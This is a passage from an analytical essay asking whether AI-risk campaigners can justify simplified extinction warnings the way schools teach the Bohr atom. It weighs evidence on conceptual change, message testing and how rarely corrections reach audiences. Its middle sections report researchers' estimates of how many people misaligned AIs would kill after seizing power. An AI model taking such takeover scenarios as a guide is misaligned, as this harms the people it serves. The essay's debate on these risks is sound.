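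The researchers found that their own lectures had covered the early models of the atom one by one, spent about five weeks on the mathematics of waves, and then introduced Schrödinger's model with little explanation of how it related to the earlier ones. Students seemed to treat it as another exercise with an equation. From autumn 2006, the lecturer returned to Bohr's model when introducing Schrödinger's and explained why Schrödinger's was better. The share of students who used only Bohr's model fell to about one in seven.

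A different lecturer had taken over by then, and students had more time for the question. But the classes did equally well on the 23 multiple-choice questions that all four exams shared, so the later students were probably no better at physics in general. Two earlier courses, one in a German secondary school and one for Greek teachers, had also compared Bohr's model of the atom with the quantum model. Afterwards, 77% of the German pupils and 99% of the Greek teachers drew a quantum atom.

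McKagan and her colleagues concluded that teaching the Bohr model is not an obstacle to learning Schrödinger's. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, that most students can overcome the obstacle with help. No group in the study was new to the Bohr model, and none could have been, because students meet it at school and in popular culture before university. Some students who used Schrödinger's model had not quite given up Bohr's. One drew a probability cloud and then wrote about the "orbiting electron".

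If the ten A-level chemists did as well as the best Colorado classes, about eight of the original 100 pupils would end up with some version of the modern model of the atom. This estimate is generous, because the Colorado students were training as engineers and had lecturers who rewrote the course when it didn't work.

### Teaching that sets out to replace an idea

Researchers have tested such teaching in many other subjects, usually on misconceptions that pupils form from everyday experience. Pacaci and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education*, combined 218 studies with 18,051 students. They looked at three strategies, all of which could be used with the Bohr atom. A teacher can create a conflict, for instance by pointing out that Bohr's theory works only for hydrogen. She can build a bridge with an intermediate model, as the Colorado lecturers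 did with Louis de Broglie's, in which the electron is a wave that runs round Bohr's ring. Or she can get pupils to think of the electron as a different kind of thing, one without a path.

The average effect was 1.10 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.19. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil who had the special teaching scored above about 86% of the comparison group. Few classroom methods do so well. But results varied a great deal between studies, so a teacher can't count on an effect of 1.10 in her own class.

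Biology pupils have the same problem. In *Thirty years of conceptual change research in biology*, Aleknavičiūtė, Lehtinen and Södervik (2023) reviewed the studies in that subject and pooled their results. They called pupils' inaccurate earlier ideas "tenacious" and noted that nobody had previously assessed the quality or effectiveness of the teaching meant to correct them.

How long the improvement lasts is less certain. Vančugovienė, Lehtinen and Södervik (2024), in *The impact of inquiry-based learning in a botanical garden on conceptual change*, noted that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of inquiry-based learning, in which pupils investigate a question themselves. The engineers in Colorado took their exam at the end of the course, when the lectures were fresh, and nobody retested them years later.

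These effects also come from lessons designed to dislodge a particular idea. For *Addressing misconceptions in university physics*, Majidy (2024) interviewed 12 people who teach quantum physics in Waterloo, Ontario. One of them asks students to predict what an experiment will do and keeps questioning them until "they don't know what to believe anymore", at which point they are ready to let go of the idea. That takes a teacher, a room and a good deal of time. Some of the 12 said that an imperfect first idea gives them something to work with, so they might not want schools to leave out the Bohr model. Majidy adds that using a model within its stated limits is different from believing that it holds everywhere, but a 16-year-old can make that distinction only if someone has stated the limits.

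### Two ways to read the figures

Hardly anyone thinks that chemistry teachers wrong the 90 pupils who never hear about orbitals. This suggests that the correction matters less than critics of the AI analogy suppose. The pupils understood why sodium and chlorine make salt, and nothing they do as adults depends on where an electron is. Taber accepted the Bohr model in secondary school because he thought a full understanding of the quantum atom was inappropriate at that level. On this view, critics who reject a simplified warning only because no correction will follow hold campaigners to a higher standard than schools. The warning would have to be judged by the other four conditions for an acceptable falsehood.

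People may instead accept the practice because they wrongly assume the correction arrives. Jeffrey and Corless were right to be confident that pupils would get the correction about negative numbers, but a teacher who is as confident about orbitals is wrong about nine pupils in ten. The lack of complaints from those nine proves little, because someone who has never heard the correction doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

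The case against the schools is stronger because the correction is so easy to give. The history that AQA prescribes is accurate about Bohr, who did suggest those orbits. A teacher introduces the falsehood by drawing the rings and saying that this is an atom. She could add that physicists have since given up the orbits, which takes one sentence, requires no quantum mechanics and reaches all 100 pupils while they are still in the room. The same course already includes the idea that new evidence can lead scientists to replace a model. Pupils who take the harder papers must even explain what is wrong with picturing particles as solid spheres, but only 37% of combined-science entries across all boards in 2024 were for those papers.

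It is fair not to worry about adults who still believe that electrons circle the nucleus in rings, since the belief does no harm, but that is a poor reason to keep telling pupils something false when a true sentence would do. Either way, the school example gives campaigners little support. If the ring model is acceptable without a correction, it is because the model explains some chemistry and nobody acts on the part that is wrong. Campaigners would have to show the same of their own message.

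## How does a campaign's audience differ from a class?

### What would replace the first message?

A chemistry teacher who draws Bohr's rings knows that they will be replaced by orbitals, which physicists settled on about a century ago. A campaigner who says that misaligned AI will kill everyone has no agreed correction to offer, because people who take the danger seriously disagree about how many would die.

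Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, come nearest to the first message. Their 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, they answer that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They add that they didn't intend the title to convey complete certainty, just as someone might shout "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison even though a brilliant doctor could conceivably save him.

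Ryan Greenblatt finds even "overwhelmingly likely" implausible. His *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), which he described as low-effort, assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. If they cared nothing for people and had no outside reason to spare them, he thought everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that might boil the oceans. But like Christiano, he thought an AI that cared very slightly might spare people, since this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources within its reach. He put the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%, then added about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and 5% for killing during the takeover itself, for a total of roughly 25%. He guessed that about 35% of people would die in the remaining 75%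 of cases, so he expected a takeover to kill about half of humanity (25% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%).

The argument is weak where it moves from an AI caring slightly about people to people surviving. In a comment on the forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader said he would pay $5 for a peach and 5 cents for an apple, yet he just eats peaches rather than giving 1% of his pantry to apples. A billionth of the reachable universe may still be a whole galaxy, and an AI might always prefer the galaxy to sparing people. Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of caring that makes people leave others alone when they give up almost nothing by doing so. The commenter thought this unlikely in an AI, and they agreed to disagree.

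In 2026 John-Clark Levin objected on LessWrong that AI would be unlikely to kill about half of humanity. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight, so either they would beat the AI early or it would exterminate them. He compared this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. Levin expected a takeover to kill about 89% of people, but he put a 63% chance on superintelligence killing fewer than 1%, because he didn't expect a takeover in most cases.

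Other predictions in the debate rest on different assumptions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%. That figure allows for the chance that no AI takes over, so it can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 25%, which assumes a takeover. The same article quoted Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and wrote that "most people could die" in that case.

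Campaigners can tell that "everyone will certainly die" is too strong without knowing the right probability, since even Yudkowsky and Soares disclaim complete certainty. But it is hard to prepare people for a better account when nobody can yet agree on one. A pupil who moves on from Bohr's model of the atom keeps its electron counts. The equivalent for a campaign's audience would be the idea these writers share, that people could lose control to a misaligned AI. The message "Misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care at all" leaves out loss of control and includes the two claims they dispute most, about the death toll and the AI's motive.

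### Nobody enrolled

In *Educational Falsehoods*, the philosopher Maxime Lepoutre (2025) defends experts who knowingly misrepresent something to the public to improve the public's understanding. He calls such a statement an "educational falsehood". He declines to base his defence on what teachers do, so it does not support an argument from schools to campaigns.

Lepoutre has three objections to the argument that experts may tell the public falsehoods because schools teach Newton's mechanics and Bohr's atom, which are false but help pupils understand the world better. Many teachers present these theories as false, for example by mentioning that Einstein's theory has superseded Newton's. Others plan to say so later, when they introduce the new theory. And pupils who have been through this a few times may come to expect that what they learn in school isn't strictly true. School falsehoods are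 therefore often announced, or at least predictable, so they don't show that a falsehood does any good when the speaker conceals it.

Lepoutre may be too generous to schools, since AQA's GCSE course doesn't cover what replaced Bohr's orbits. But the argument from schools still fails. If a teacher tells her class that her model is false, her example supports only campaigners who admit the same about their message. If she hides it, her own conduct needs a justification, so it can't serve as one for campaigners.

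Campaigners also speak to people who have even less reason to expect a simplification. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who normally made videos about romance novels, climate change and tech tips got advice on spreading the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. The article didn't accuse any of them of saying anything false. But a viewer who follows a channel for its romance novels didn't come to study AI, and if she hears a simplified account of extinction there, she gets no indication that it is only a first lesson.

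Unlike a campaign's viewers, pupils have enrolled, though their consent is limited, since the law makes young children go to school and nobody asks them about the syllabus. But examiners set the syllabus in public, parents can read it, and undergraduates choose their courses knowing roughly what they involve. Viewers can stop watching, which pupils can't do, but this hardly protects them from a false video, because they would have to know it was false before they could object.

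The speaker also has less control over how an unknown audience interprets the words. Lepoutre notes that experts may recognise a statement as a simplification when laypeople don't. According to Axios, a 10% "p(doom)", or probability of catastrophe, can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Axios said people outside heard it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. A teacher can ask the class a question to check what they think she meant, while someone whose post reaches millions of strangers finds out from their reactions.

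### Understanding or action

Teachers want pupils to understand a subject better, but campaigners want people to act, so they test whether their messages prompt action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted the public to press for rules on AI, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they asked which warnings would get people to do so.

On 20 and 21 October 2025, researchers surveyed 1,063 people in the United States to find out which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They had written three messages on each of six themes. Each of the survey's 15 questions showed four messages at random, and the respondent picked the strongest and the weakest. Each respondent therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different ones, which let the researchers rank all 18 without asking anyone to sort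 a long list.

Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, although a single unpopular message about an AI therapist accounted for much of the mental-health result. Existential risk came last, ranking worst or second-worst for most groups and only fourth of six even among 18- to 24-year-olds.

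The ranking only compares the messages with each other, so the lowest could still move some people and the highest might move few. Nobody counted signatures or letters. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction.

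More importantly, no one asked the respondents what they had understood. A chemistry teacher choosing between Rutherford's atom and Bohr's might try both and see which class could explain table salt. The campaigners instead tested which message made people keenest to write to their representative. That was sensible for their purpose, but it can't show that a message improves anyone's understanding.

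Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, objects to this way of choosing messages. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He worries about organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. He cites a large study by an unnamed British group, which found that warnings about extinction had largely failed, warnings about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage worked better, and warnings about job loss and harm to children moved people to act. He expects many more such messages. When he hears an argument against AI, he now considers whether the speaker holds a consistent position or is just promoting whatever will sway people at the moment.

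Ng is an advocate too. In the same letter he supports a White House proposal to stop states from passing laws that limit AI development. But his complaint doesn't depend on his politics, because a false message can do as well in a survey as a true one.

Campaigners can reply that they test only claims they already believe. Someone with six true claims and thirty seconds to speak has to choose, and may as well choose the one people will listen to. Ng himself accepts that warfare, the environment, jobs and children all deserve serious attention. Teachers choose in the same way when they explain acids with lemon juice because the class has tasted it. This is a good reply on whether each claim is honest, provided campaigners check the claims before the survey and drop the false ones, however well they poll.

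A true story can mislead people about how often something happens. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present-day harm, "regardless of how common they may be". Their main example is the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. They acknowledge that his story leads people to believe such deaths are more common than they may be, because people judge frequency by how easily an example comes to mind. A campaigner who follows their advice therefore expects that the audience may overestimate the risk.

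Lepoutre distinguishes an educator, who starts from what the audience values and gives it the information it needs to act on those values, from an issue advocate, who wants to mobilise people for ends the advocate considers important. Trippenbach and colleagues are somewhere in between. They start from harms people already care about, but hope the resulting laws on safety testing, independent audits and liability will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A worker who signs a petition because she fears for her job may well be glad of independent audits, but they won't necessarily save her job.

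A commenter on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that Soares cared far more about the long-run fate of the universe than about whether AI literally kills everyone, whereas most people care more about themselves and their families. The claim that AI would almost certainly kill everyone was therefore convenient for Soares, and the commenter wanted to be sure he had checked it as carefully as he would an inconvenient one. Anyone who made the claim without believing it would be deceiving people, like a climate activist who said that missing the next emissions target would soon kill 100% of humans. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. Every plausible future he saw for humanity after such an AI passed through something he would call death, and he doubted that most people, on reflection, care mainly about themselves and their loved ones.

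If the survey result holds, a knowingly false message about extinction is harder to defend. A campaign that only wants regulation can make true claims about jobs and children, which seem to work better. If the campaign specifically wants to teach people about the risk of extinction, a falsehood that merely alarms them doesn't serve that purpose.

### Acting on the first message

The survey result may already be out of date. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was resigning from Anthropic, accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, his post passed 100 million views within days. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres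 in the meantime and were more willing to hear bad news about AI. Viewing a post doesn't show that someone would sign anything, but the episode suggests that a two-day survey in October 2025 couldn't permanently settle whether talk of extinction moves people.

A campaign's audience can respond soon after hearing the first message. In one case, within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP had proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to ban superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for other senators the following week.

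No one has shown that Coxon was telling a lie-to-children, and Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate". But Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who described how repetition alone can make a claim seem plausible. This can happen to a false claim as easily as to a true one, so politicians might have responded just as fast if Coxon had posted something he knew to be exaggerated.

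Pupils rarely get the chance to vote or donate on the basis of a simplified lesson. A 16-year-old who believes in Bohr's orbits can lose a mark in a later exam, but an adult who believes a warning about AI can act on it the same evening. Ng gives nuclear power as an example of the harm that can follow. In his telling, oil companies spread exaggerated fears about its safety, the public and its governments held back the industry, and the fuels people burned instead caused millions of early deaths through air pollution. The history is more complicated, but he is right that exaggerating a danger isn't necessarily cautious.

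Defenders of the first message can say that people don't act on the part that is false, which would make the message comparable to the Bohr atom. This defense has some support from people who reject the message. Greenblatt thinks that, given most people's outlook, the difference between a takeover that kills 25% of humanity and one that kills 90% shouldn't much change what they do. Levin agrees, though he disputes Greenblatt's number.

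Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance that misaligned AI takes over. Her own chance of dying in the takeover is about 10% on Greenblatt's figures, about 18% on Levin's, and 20% on the first message. She wouldn't board a plane at any of those odds, so the exaggeration makes no difference if she only has to decide whether to sign a petition for safety testing.

The size of the risk affects how much a person should give up to reduce it. Someone weighing a lifelong ban on advanced AI against the diseases it might cure, or thinking of leaving a career or giving away her savings, has reason to care whether the risk is 10% or 20%. The most extreme response is violence, and Nolan (2026) reported in April, in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, that hostility to AI was starting to turn violent. People are angry about AI for many reasons, including jobs and electricity bills, and it would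 be unfair to blame simplified warnings without evidence. But someone who thinks death from AI is only possible should not say it is certain, especially to a person deciding how far to go against AI.

### What campaigners share with teachers

Campaigners have some of the same reasons to simplify as teachers. Lepoutre lists four circumstances that make an accurate explanation hard to give: the subject is complicated, the audience knows little about it, the matter is urgent, and other speakers are actively spreading confusion. Teachers face the first two every day. Campaigners face them to a greater degree, because Greenblatt's estimate depends partly on whether aliens or distant civilisations might compensate an AI for keeping people alive. A campaigner can't explain that to a stranger in a sentence, just as a chemistry teacher can't explain the Schrödinger equation in one lesson.

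Trippenbach and colleagues add that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, even when they are well educated and know about the tendency. This would make it hard to convey how quickly AI might improve once it helps to build its successors. The researchers admit to having no direct experimental evidence that this is what puts people off warnings about AI. If it is, campaigners face a similar problem to a physics teacher whose pupils expect every moving object to slow down by itself.

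Teachers and campaigners both have limited time, but a teacher who doesn't finish in an hour's lesson can continue the next week, and the material will still be the same. If campaigners are right about the danger, they can't wait for the public to take a course. Unlike most chemistry teachers, campaigners also face well-funded opponents who tell their audience that the basic claims are false.

These pressures are good reasons to say less, and a campaigner can leave out the aliens without saying anything false. Whether the pressures can ever justify saying something false depends on the harder cases, where every short, true version seems to leave people believing something worse.

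## Do mass audiences get the correction?

A campaigner who gives the public a simple, false first message may sincerely intend to correct it, and may even have put the refined version free online. The correction is then available, but it is delivered only when it reaches the people who got the first message. Someone who has published a correction can easily believe that she has delivered it.

Any 16-year-old in England can look up orbitals, the correction to the Bohr atom, on a phone, but only about one in ten starts the course that teaches it. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares qualify the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a website, but a commuter who sees the title on a train doesn't see that explanation.

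It is hard to measure how often corrections reach the people who saw the original claim, because a researcher has to know who those people were and then check whether they also saw the correction. The best evidence comes from false news stories, medical research, social media and cigarette advertising. Unlike a school, the original speaker in each of these cases had not planned a correction. A campaigner who plans one might do better, but she would depend on much the same websites, newspapers and broadcasters.

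### Fact-checks of false news

*Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) tracked the web visits of 2,525 Americans from 7 October to 14 November 2016, just before and after the vote. The polling company YouGov recorded the visits, so the study didn't rely on participants' memories. It counted visits to websites that publish factually dubious stories and to four fact-checkers: PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, Snopes and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker.

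They estimated that 44.3% of American adults visited an untrustworthy site in that time and that 25.3% visited a fact-check. Of the people who visited an untrustworthy site, 42% also visited a fact-check (18.6 / 44.3), compared with 12% of everyone else (6.7 / 55.7). Presumably people who read a lot about politics online come across both.

But a fact-check corrects a false story only if it is about that story. The researchers could identify 111 participants who had read an article that a fact-checker had specifically rebutted, and three of them (2.7%) also read the rebuttal. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as 7 or 8%, though that would still leave more than 90% of readers without the correction. Few readers seem to have looked for a correction, either. Guess and colleagues found that people went to Google within thirty seconds after only 2.0% of visits to untrustworthy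 sites, half the rate for serious news.

Web records miss corrections that people hear elsewhere, such as on the evening news or from a friend. Surveys that count any official source get much higher figures. *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries* reports what people remembered about rumours from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. For the most widespread rumour, about drugs, 48.6% of respondents had seen a fact-check. The figure was 40.3% for the next, about the weather, and no more than 25% for each of the others. On average, fewer than half of the people who had come across a rumour had also seen its fact-check.

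These answers depend on memory, and someone who never believed a rumour may wrongly recall reading that it was false. People were also following the news unusually closely early in the pandemic. For an ordinary false story, the share of readers who get the correction is probably between the 3% in the web records and the half or less in people's own reports.

### What newspapers do with a refutation

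A campaigner might hope that journalists will report her refined message because they reported the first one. Medical news is a fair comparison because early findings often turn out to be wrong and later studies publicly correct them.

*Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) searched a press database for newspaper articles about 4,723 studies that linked a disease to a risk factor or a biological marker, such as a gene. It then compared the studies' findings with later meta-analyses, which pool all the studies of a question. Newspapers had covered 53 studies that were the first on their question. The meta-analyses failed to confirm 35 of these, because the pooled results showed either no such effect or one less than half as large as the first study had reported.

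Newspapers had published 234 articles about those 35 findings. The researchers found only four articles that told readers later research had refuted a finding. All four were about the same 2003 claim, that people with a certain gene are more likely to become depressed after stressful events. The original study got 50 newspaper articles. Eleven later studies failed to find the effect, and no newspaper covered any of them. The four articles came after a 2009 meta-analysis contradicted the claim.

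In one case, newspapers gave readers a newer result without telling them that it contradicted an older one. A 1999 study found that people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had 70% more of a protein called the dopamine transporter in part of the brain, and 22 newspaper articles covered it. Ten years later, another study found 19% less of the protein on the left side and no difference on the right. Three newspapers reported this without mentioning the contradiction, though two of them had covered the earlier result.

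Dumas-Mallet and colleagues counted articles, not readers, and left out television. They also searched only the month after each study came out, so they would have missed an article about the depression gene published years later. Four articles is therefore a low estimate of what the press eventually published. The imbalance is still very large, probably because newspapers tend to ignore findings of no effect. They covered none of the 174 first studies in the database with such findings, and they would probably treat a campaign's correction, such as "AI might kill fewer people than we said," the same way. A famous campaigner who admitted exaggerating would probably make headlines, but her opponents would be most eager to spread them.

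### Notes on social-media posts

A correction is more likely to reach the audience if it appears in the same place as the claim. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers can propose a short note on a misleading post. If enough raters who normally disagree with each other find the note helpful, X shows it under the post to all later viewers, who don't have to click on anything to read it.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 on which someone had proposed a note. X eventually showed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with similar posts that never got a note, weighted so that their views, likes and reposts had followed the same path until the note appeared. Notes reduced views after they appeared by an estimated 13.5%, but total views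 by only 5.5%.

The gap between those two percentages shows how late the notes came. The average noted post had 2.73 million views two days after its note appeared, about 160,000 fewer than the 2.89 million it would have had without one. If 160,000 is 13.5% of the views the post would otherwise have received after the note appeared, those views would have numbered about 1.18 million. The other 1.71 million came before the note, which is about 63% of the views the post actually received (1.71 / 2.73).

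People who saw the post early don't see the note unless they return. Alerting everyone who had liked, reposted or replied to the post would reach few of them, because those actions together amount to less than 1% of its views. The 63% is an average that very popular posts dominate, and one person can view a post several times. But Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found the same problem in a larger sample of 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. Half of a typical post's reposts in the first 36 hours came within about six hours, and only 13.5% of the notes that X ended up showing had appeared by then. The median delay between post and note was 18.1 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) puts it at 15.3 hours, with a mean of 65.7 because some notes come days later.

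Speed made a large difference. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes cut a post's total reposts by 15.3%, and would have cut them by 53.1% if every note had appeared two hours after the post. Very late notes may do harm. Slaughter and colleagues found that when a note came more than 47 hours after the post, views grew by 13.6% more than in the comparison posts, perhaps because the note drew attention to something people had stopped reading. They warn that this pattern may have other causes. If the note did draw that attention, a late correction can introduce new people to the claim, but they at least see the correction with it.

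All these figures describe posts that got a note, but most candidate posts never get one. X showed a note on about 17% of the posts in Slaughter's sample. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined some 30,000 volunteer-written notes on health posts and found that 87.9% never collected enough votes for a verdict, so ordinary users never saw them. Some of those notes were no doubt poor or unnecessary, but others were corrections that readers could have used.

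X has since made the system faster and larger. In September 2025 it began to let AI programs propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones to show. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X's owner, SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the number of notes shown each day has since risen by 86%, with help from the AI writers. One AI writer accounted for 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. When it and at least one other writer proposed notes on the same post, it was first 60% of the time. The share of views that come before the note has therefore probably fallen since 2023, but Miller and colleagues don't report the figure.

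Human raters may now be the bottleneck. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), volunteers and programs submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that the total number of ratings hardly changed (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). The paper also found posts on Bluesky that repeated claims from posts on X that received notes. Some appeared before any helpful note existed, so even a system that copied notes from X to Bluesky would not have reached their first readers.

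An AI campaigner can correct her own post without waiting for raters. If she already knows the refined version, she can post it as a reply at once, but she could also have included it in the original post. If she holds it back until the audience is ready for it, most of the people who saw the post won't see the correction.

### What a court order achieved

The corrections so far depended on volunteers, journalists or the reader's own curiosity, but American tobacco companies had to pay for theirs. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades. She ordered them to publish statements on five subjects, including the addictiveness of nicotine and the false promise of "light" cigarettes. The companies appealed, and the first statements appeared only in November 2017. According to *Prevalence and Characteristics of Twitter Posts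 About Court-Ordered, Tobacco-Related Corrective Statements*, the order required full-page advertisements in at least 50 newspapers and prime-time spots on the major television networks five times a week for a year.

Chido-Amajuoyi, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*, used a national survey of 3,484 people. Between late January and early May 2018, respondents were asked whether they had seen newspaper or television messages saying that a federal court had ordered tobacco companies to make statements about the dangers of smoking. An estimated 40.6% of adults had seen them, including 50.5% of current smokers.

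That is about fifteen times the rate at which readers of false articles found the matching fact-check, though the survey figure relies on memory and the fact-check figure on web records. The survey figure may understate the final reach, because the television spots ran until November. It was 78.3% among smokers who returned the survey in April or May, but there were only 48 of them. But only about a third of the people who received the survey answered it, and those who remembered that a court ordered some statements may not have remembered what the statements said.

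Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues considered 40.6% disappointing. A government campaign in which former smokers told their stories had reached almost 80% of smokers in three months. So a message can reach most of a national audience if someone pays for enough repetition.

*Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements* explains that the companies also had to attach the statements to cigarette packets from November 2018. This comes closest to what a school does, because the correction goes to the people who use the product. But many of the people the companies had misled never got a correction, because they died before the statements began in November 2017.

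Few AI campaigns could afford a year of prime-time television, and none faces a court order to buy it. A group with a limited budget would have to split its money between spreading its slogan and explaining the qualifications. Its staff might well decide each time that spreading the slogan was more urgent.

### Three minutes with a text about AI

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, posted a pilot study on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. He gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. Twenty were friends and family, and he recruited the other 80 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They spent an average of about three minutes on the text. Afterwards, 79% said it had made them more concerned about these risks, and 21% said much more concerned. About 80% said they had become more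 supportive of federal regulation.

These numbers probably overstate the effect. Participants judged the change in their own views right after reading, when they could easily guess what the researcher hoped to hear, and some knew him personally. Nobody read an unrelated text for comparison. But three minutes of reading could quite plausibly make a person more worried about AI, at least for a while.

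Wilson describes no later contact with the participants, which is reasonable because he wasn't testing corrections and had no reason to think his texts needed one. Still, it shows how little time a first message may get. The 80 paid participants cost $125.71, or about $1.57 each, so a second short survey a month later might have cost roughly the same. A campaigner who planned to correct a simplified message could use such a survey to find out how many people would come back for the refined version.

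The refined version would also have to be short. Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths from an AI takeover, for example, would be hard to explain in three minutes, even to someone paid to read it.

### From a million viewers to the refined version

Most viewers of an online video aren't paid to watch it, and a campaigner who wants them to read a refined version usually has to ask them to follow a link. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives some idea of how many would. In May 2025 a small YouTube channel, Siliconversations, released a video that urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI, using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views.

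A video by ControlAI and the channel Rational Animations got 1.4 million views but probably produced comparatively few emails, according to the post, which bases this on conversations with people at both organisations. If it produced fewer than 2,000, the rate was below 0.15% of views. The post also lists other videos with links under them and suggests asking the organisations they link to how much traffic they got.

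Suppose a million people watch a video containing a knowingly simplified message, and the presenter spends most of the video urging them to read the refined version.

| Step | Rate | Basis | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the first message | – | Assumed | 1,000,000 |
| Follow the link | 2.5% | Measured, but for sending an email | 25,000 |
| Read far enough to find the correction | 50% | Assumed | 12,500 |

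On these figures, about 1.25% of the audience reads the correction. The 50% is a guess, but even if everyone who followed the link read to the end, 975,000 people would still have only the first message. If the link did no better than the one in the Rational Animations video, at most about 1,400 people would follow it and 700 would read the correction.

The 2.5% is the weakest part of the calculation. It treats each view as one person and each email as one sender. More people might follow a link to read something than to write to a politician, since reading commits them to nothing. But fewer might follow it if the video had already told them that everyone will die, because they would think they knew the main point. The campaigner could also try other methods, such as a second video to the same subscribers or a paid advertisement to people who watched the first.

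The video would have to do almost eight times better than the table's estimate to match even the share of pupils who go on from the Bohr atom to A-level chemistry.

### Who is left with the first message

Corrections tend to reach people who were already well informed. In the tobacco survey, 34.5% of adults with no education beyond high school had seen the statements, compared with 41.6% of college graduates. The gap remained after Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the groups. Adults under 35 were slightly less likely to have seen the statements than any other age group.

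Whether people see corrections also depends on their interest. *Trust the crowd* summarises Bhalla and Ray's study of more than 7 million Twitter users in the United States and India, which found that mostly the heaviest users saw or engaged with fact-checks. Users who followed partisan news outlets on either side were less likely to follow fact-checkers. *Trust the crowd* itself tested fact-checks on people who were certain to see them, and suggests that in ordinary life the main obstacle may be getting fact-checks to people, more than getting people to trust the source.

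AI outreach also has heavy users. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* describes how its writer learnt about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might arrive. He listened to a long interview with two of its authors, read the full text, watched two videos about it and then edited clips of further interviews, noticing new details each time. He also has the impression, from talking to viewers, that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels. If so, a correction on those channels would reach the same enthusiasts several times, while someone who saw one alarming clip among unrelated videos would probably never hear of it.

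Campaigners may not notice this, because the people who write to them, comment on their posts and come to their events are mostly enthusiasts too. Someone who argues about Greenblatt's estimates every week could easily overestimate how many people have heard of them.

A defender of the simplified message could reply that not everyone needs the correction. If the simplified message persuades the public to care about AI, and senators and their staff then get the correction in a briefing, the laws may turn out well even though most voters never hear it. Governments regulated tobacco without waiting for every smoker to understand the chemistry of nicotine. This argument about policy is reasonable and may be true, but it abandons the comparison with a classroom, where the correction is meant for the pupils who heard the falsehood.

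## Does a late correction undo the first message?

A person can read a correction, believe it, remember it, and still reason from the claim it corrected. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Getting a refined version to the audience is hard, and because of this effect it may not be enough. The standard experiment uses a story about a fire.

### The warehouse fire

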